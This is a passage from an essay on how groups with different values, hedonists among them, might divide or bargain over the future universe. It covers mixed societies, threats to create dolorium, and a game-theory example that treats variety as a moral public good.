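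Sometimes a mixture of what each side values can satisfy both better than splitting the universe between them. Forethought's example is a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which might please people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom. If such a society were 80 percent as good as possible on each view, both groups should prefer it to getting half the universe each. But hedonium leaves out everything that doesn't efficiently produce pleasure, so a mixture may score very badly by the hedonist's standard.

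People who seem content with little may not stay that way. Forethought points out that the very rich may already have enough of the goods whose added value falls quickly, so that any remaining desires grow in proportion to resources. Dai's argument that some values hardly matter until resources become abundant raises the same worry. Two sides could both be satisfied with an agreement at the start, yet want the same distant galaxies a million years later.

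Dividing the universe also fails if some people think hedonium is bad wherever it exists. Someone who regards it as a desecration won't let it fill 99.99 percent of the universe in exchange for a pleasant home, and Pearce's comparison with a rock on the moon won't persuade them. If such people were a majority, they might ban hedonium everywhere. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to current laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as bans on the best goods that money can buy.

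Caring strongly about what happens elsewhere also invites threats, such as a threat to make dolorium. Forethought warns that if bad things count for much more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. If each unit of dolorium cancelled 1,000 units of hedonium, dolorium made from just 0.1 percent of the resources would outweigh all the hedonium made from the rest.

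Finally, a machine or dictator that already controls everything has nobody to bargain with. It might still hedge or respect people's rights, but nobody could force it to. Knutsson describes an argument that even such an agent has reason to hold back. In a very large universe, there may be many similar agents with different values, and what one of them does is some evidence of what the others will do. So a hedonist ruler who wipes out everyone who disagrees should expect more rulers elsewhere to wipe out hedonists. This would be fragile protection for the ruler's subjects, because the argument relies on a disputed kind of decision theory in which a choice can matter because of what it indicates as well as what it causes.

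### Variety as a shared project

Groups might bargain over what to build as well as where to build it. In his replies to comments on the Saturation View, MacAskill suggests that variety could be a moral public good, something many groups want on moral grounds but none would provide alone. If everyone pursues the best possible life for themselves, they may all choose the same one, and the universe could end up much more uniform than any of them would like.

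Suppose there are ten groups. Each can live the best kind of life, worth 10 to itself, or a different kind of its own, worth 9. Each group also gains 0.5 for every kind of life that exists anywhere. If all ten choose the best life, each gets 10 + 0.5 = 10.5. A group that switched alone would get 9 + 1 = 10, so none switches. But if one group keeps the best life and the other nine each live their own kind, the first group gets 15 and each of the others gets 14. They need an agreement to do this because any of the nine could gain 0.5 by going back to the best life while the others kept their word.

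Hedonists who place no value on variety would gain nothing from this agreement, so the other groups would have to offer them extra resources to join. The amount might be small. If the best pattern yields 5 units of pleasure per unit of resources and a very different one yields 4.99, a hedonist with 100 units of resources needs only about 0.2 more to produce the same total with the second pattern. People who want a varied universe could therefore give up a small fraction of their resources to persuade hedonists to make many kinds of hedonium, provided the best kinds are about equally efficient.
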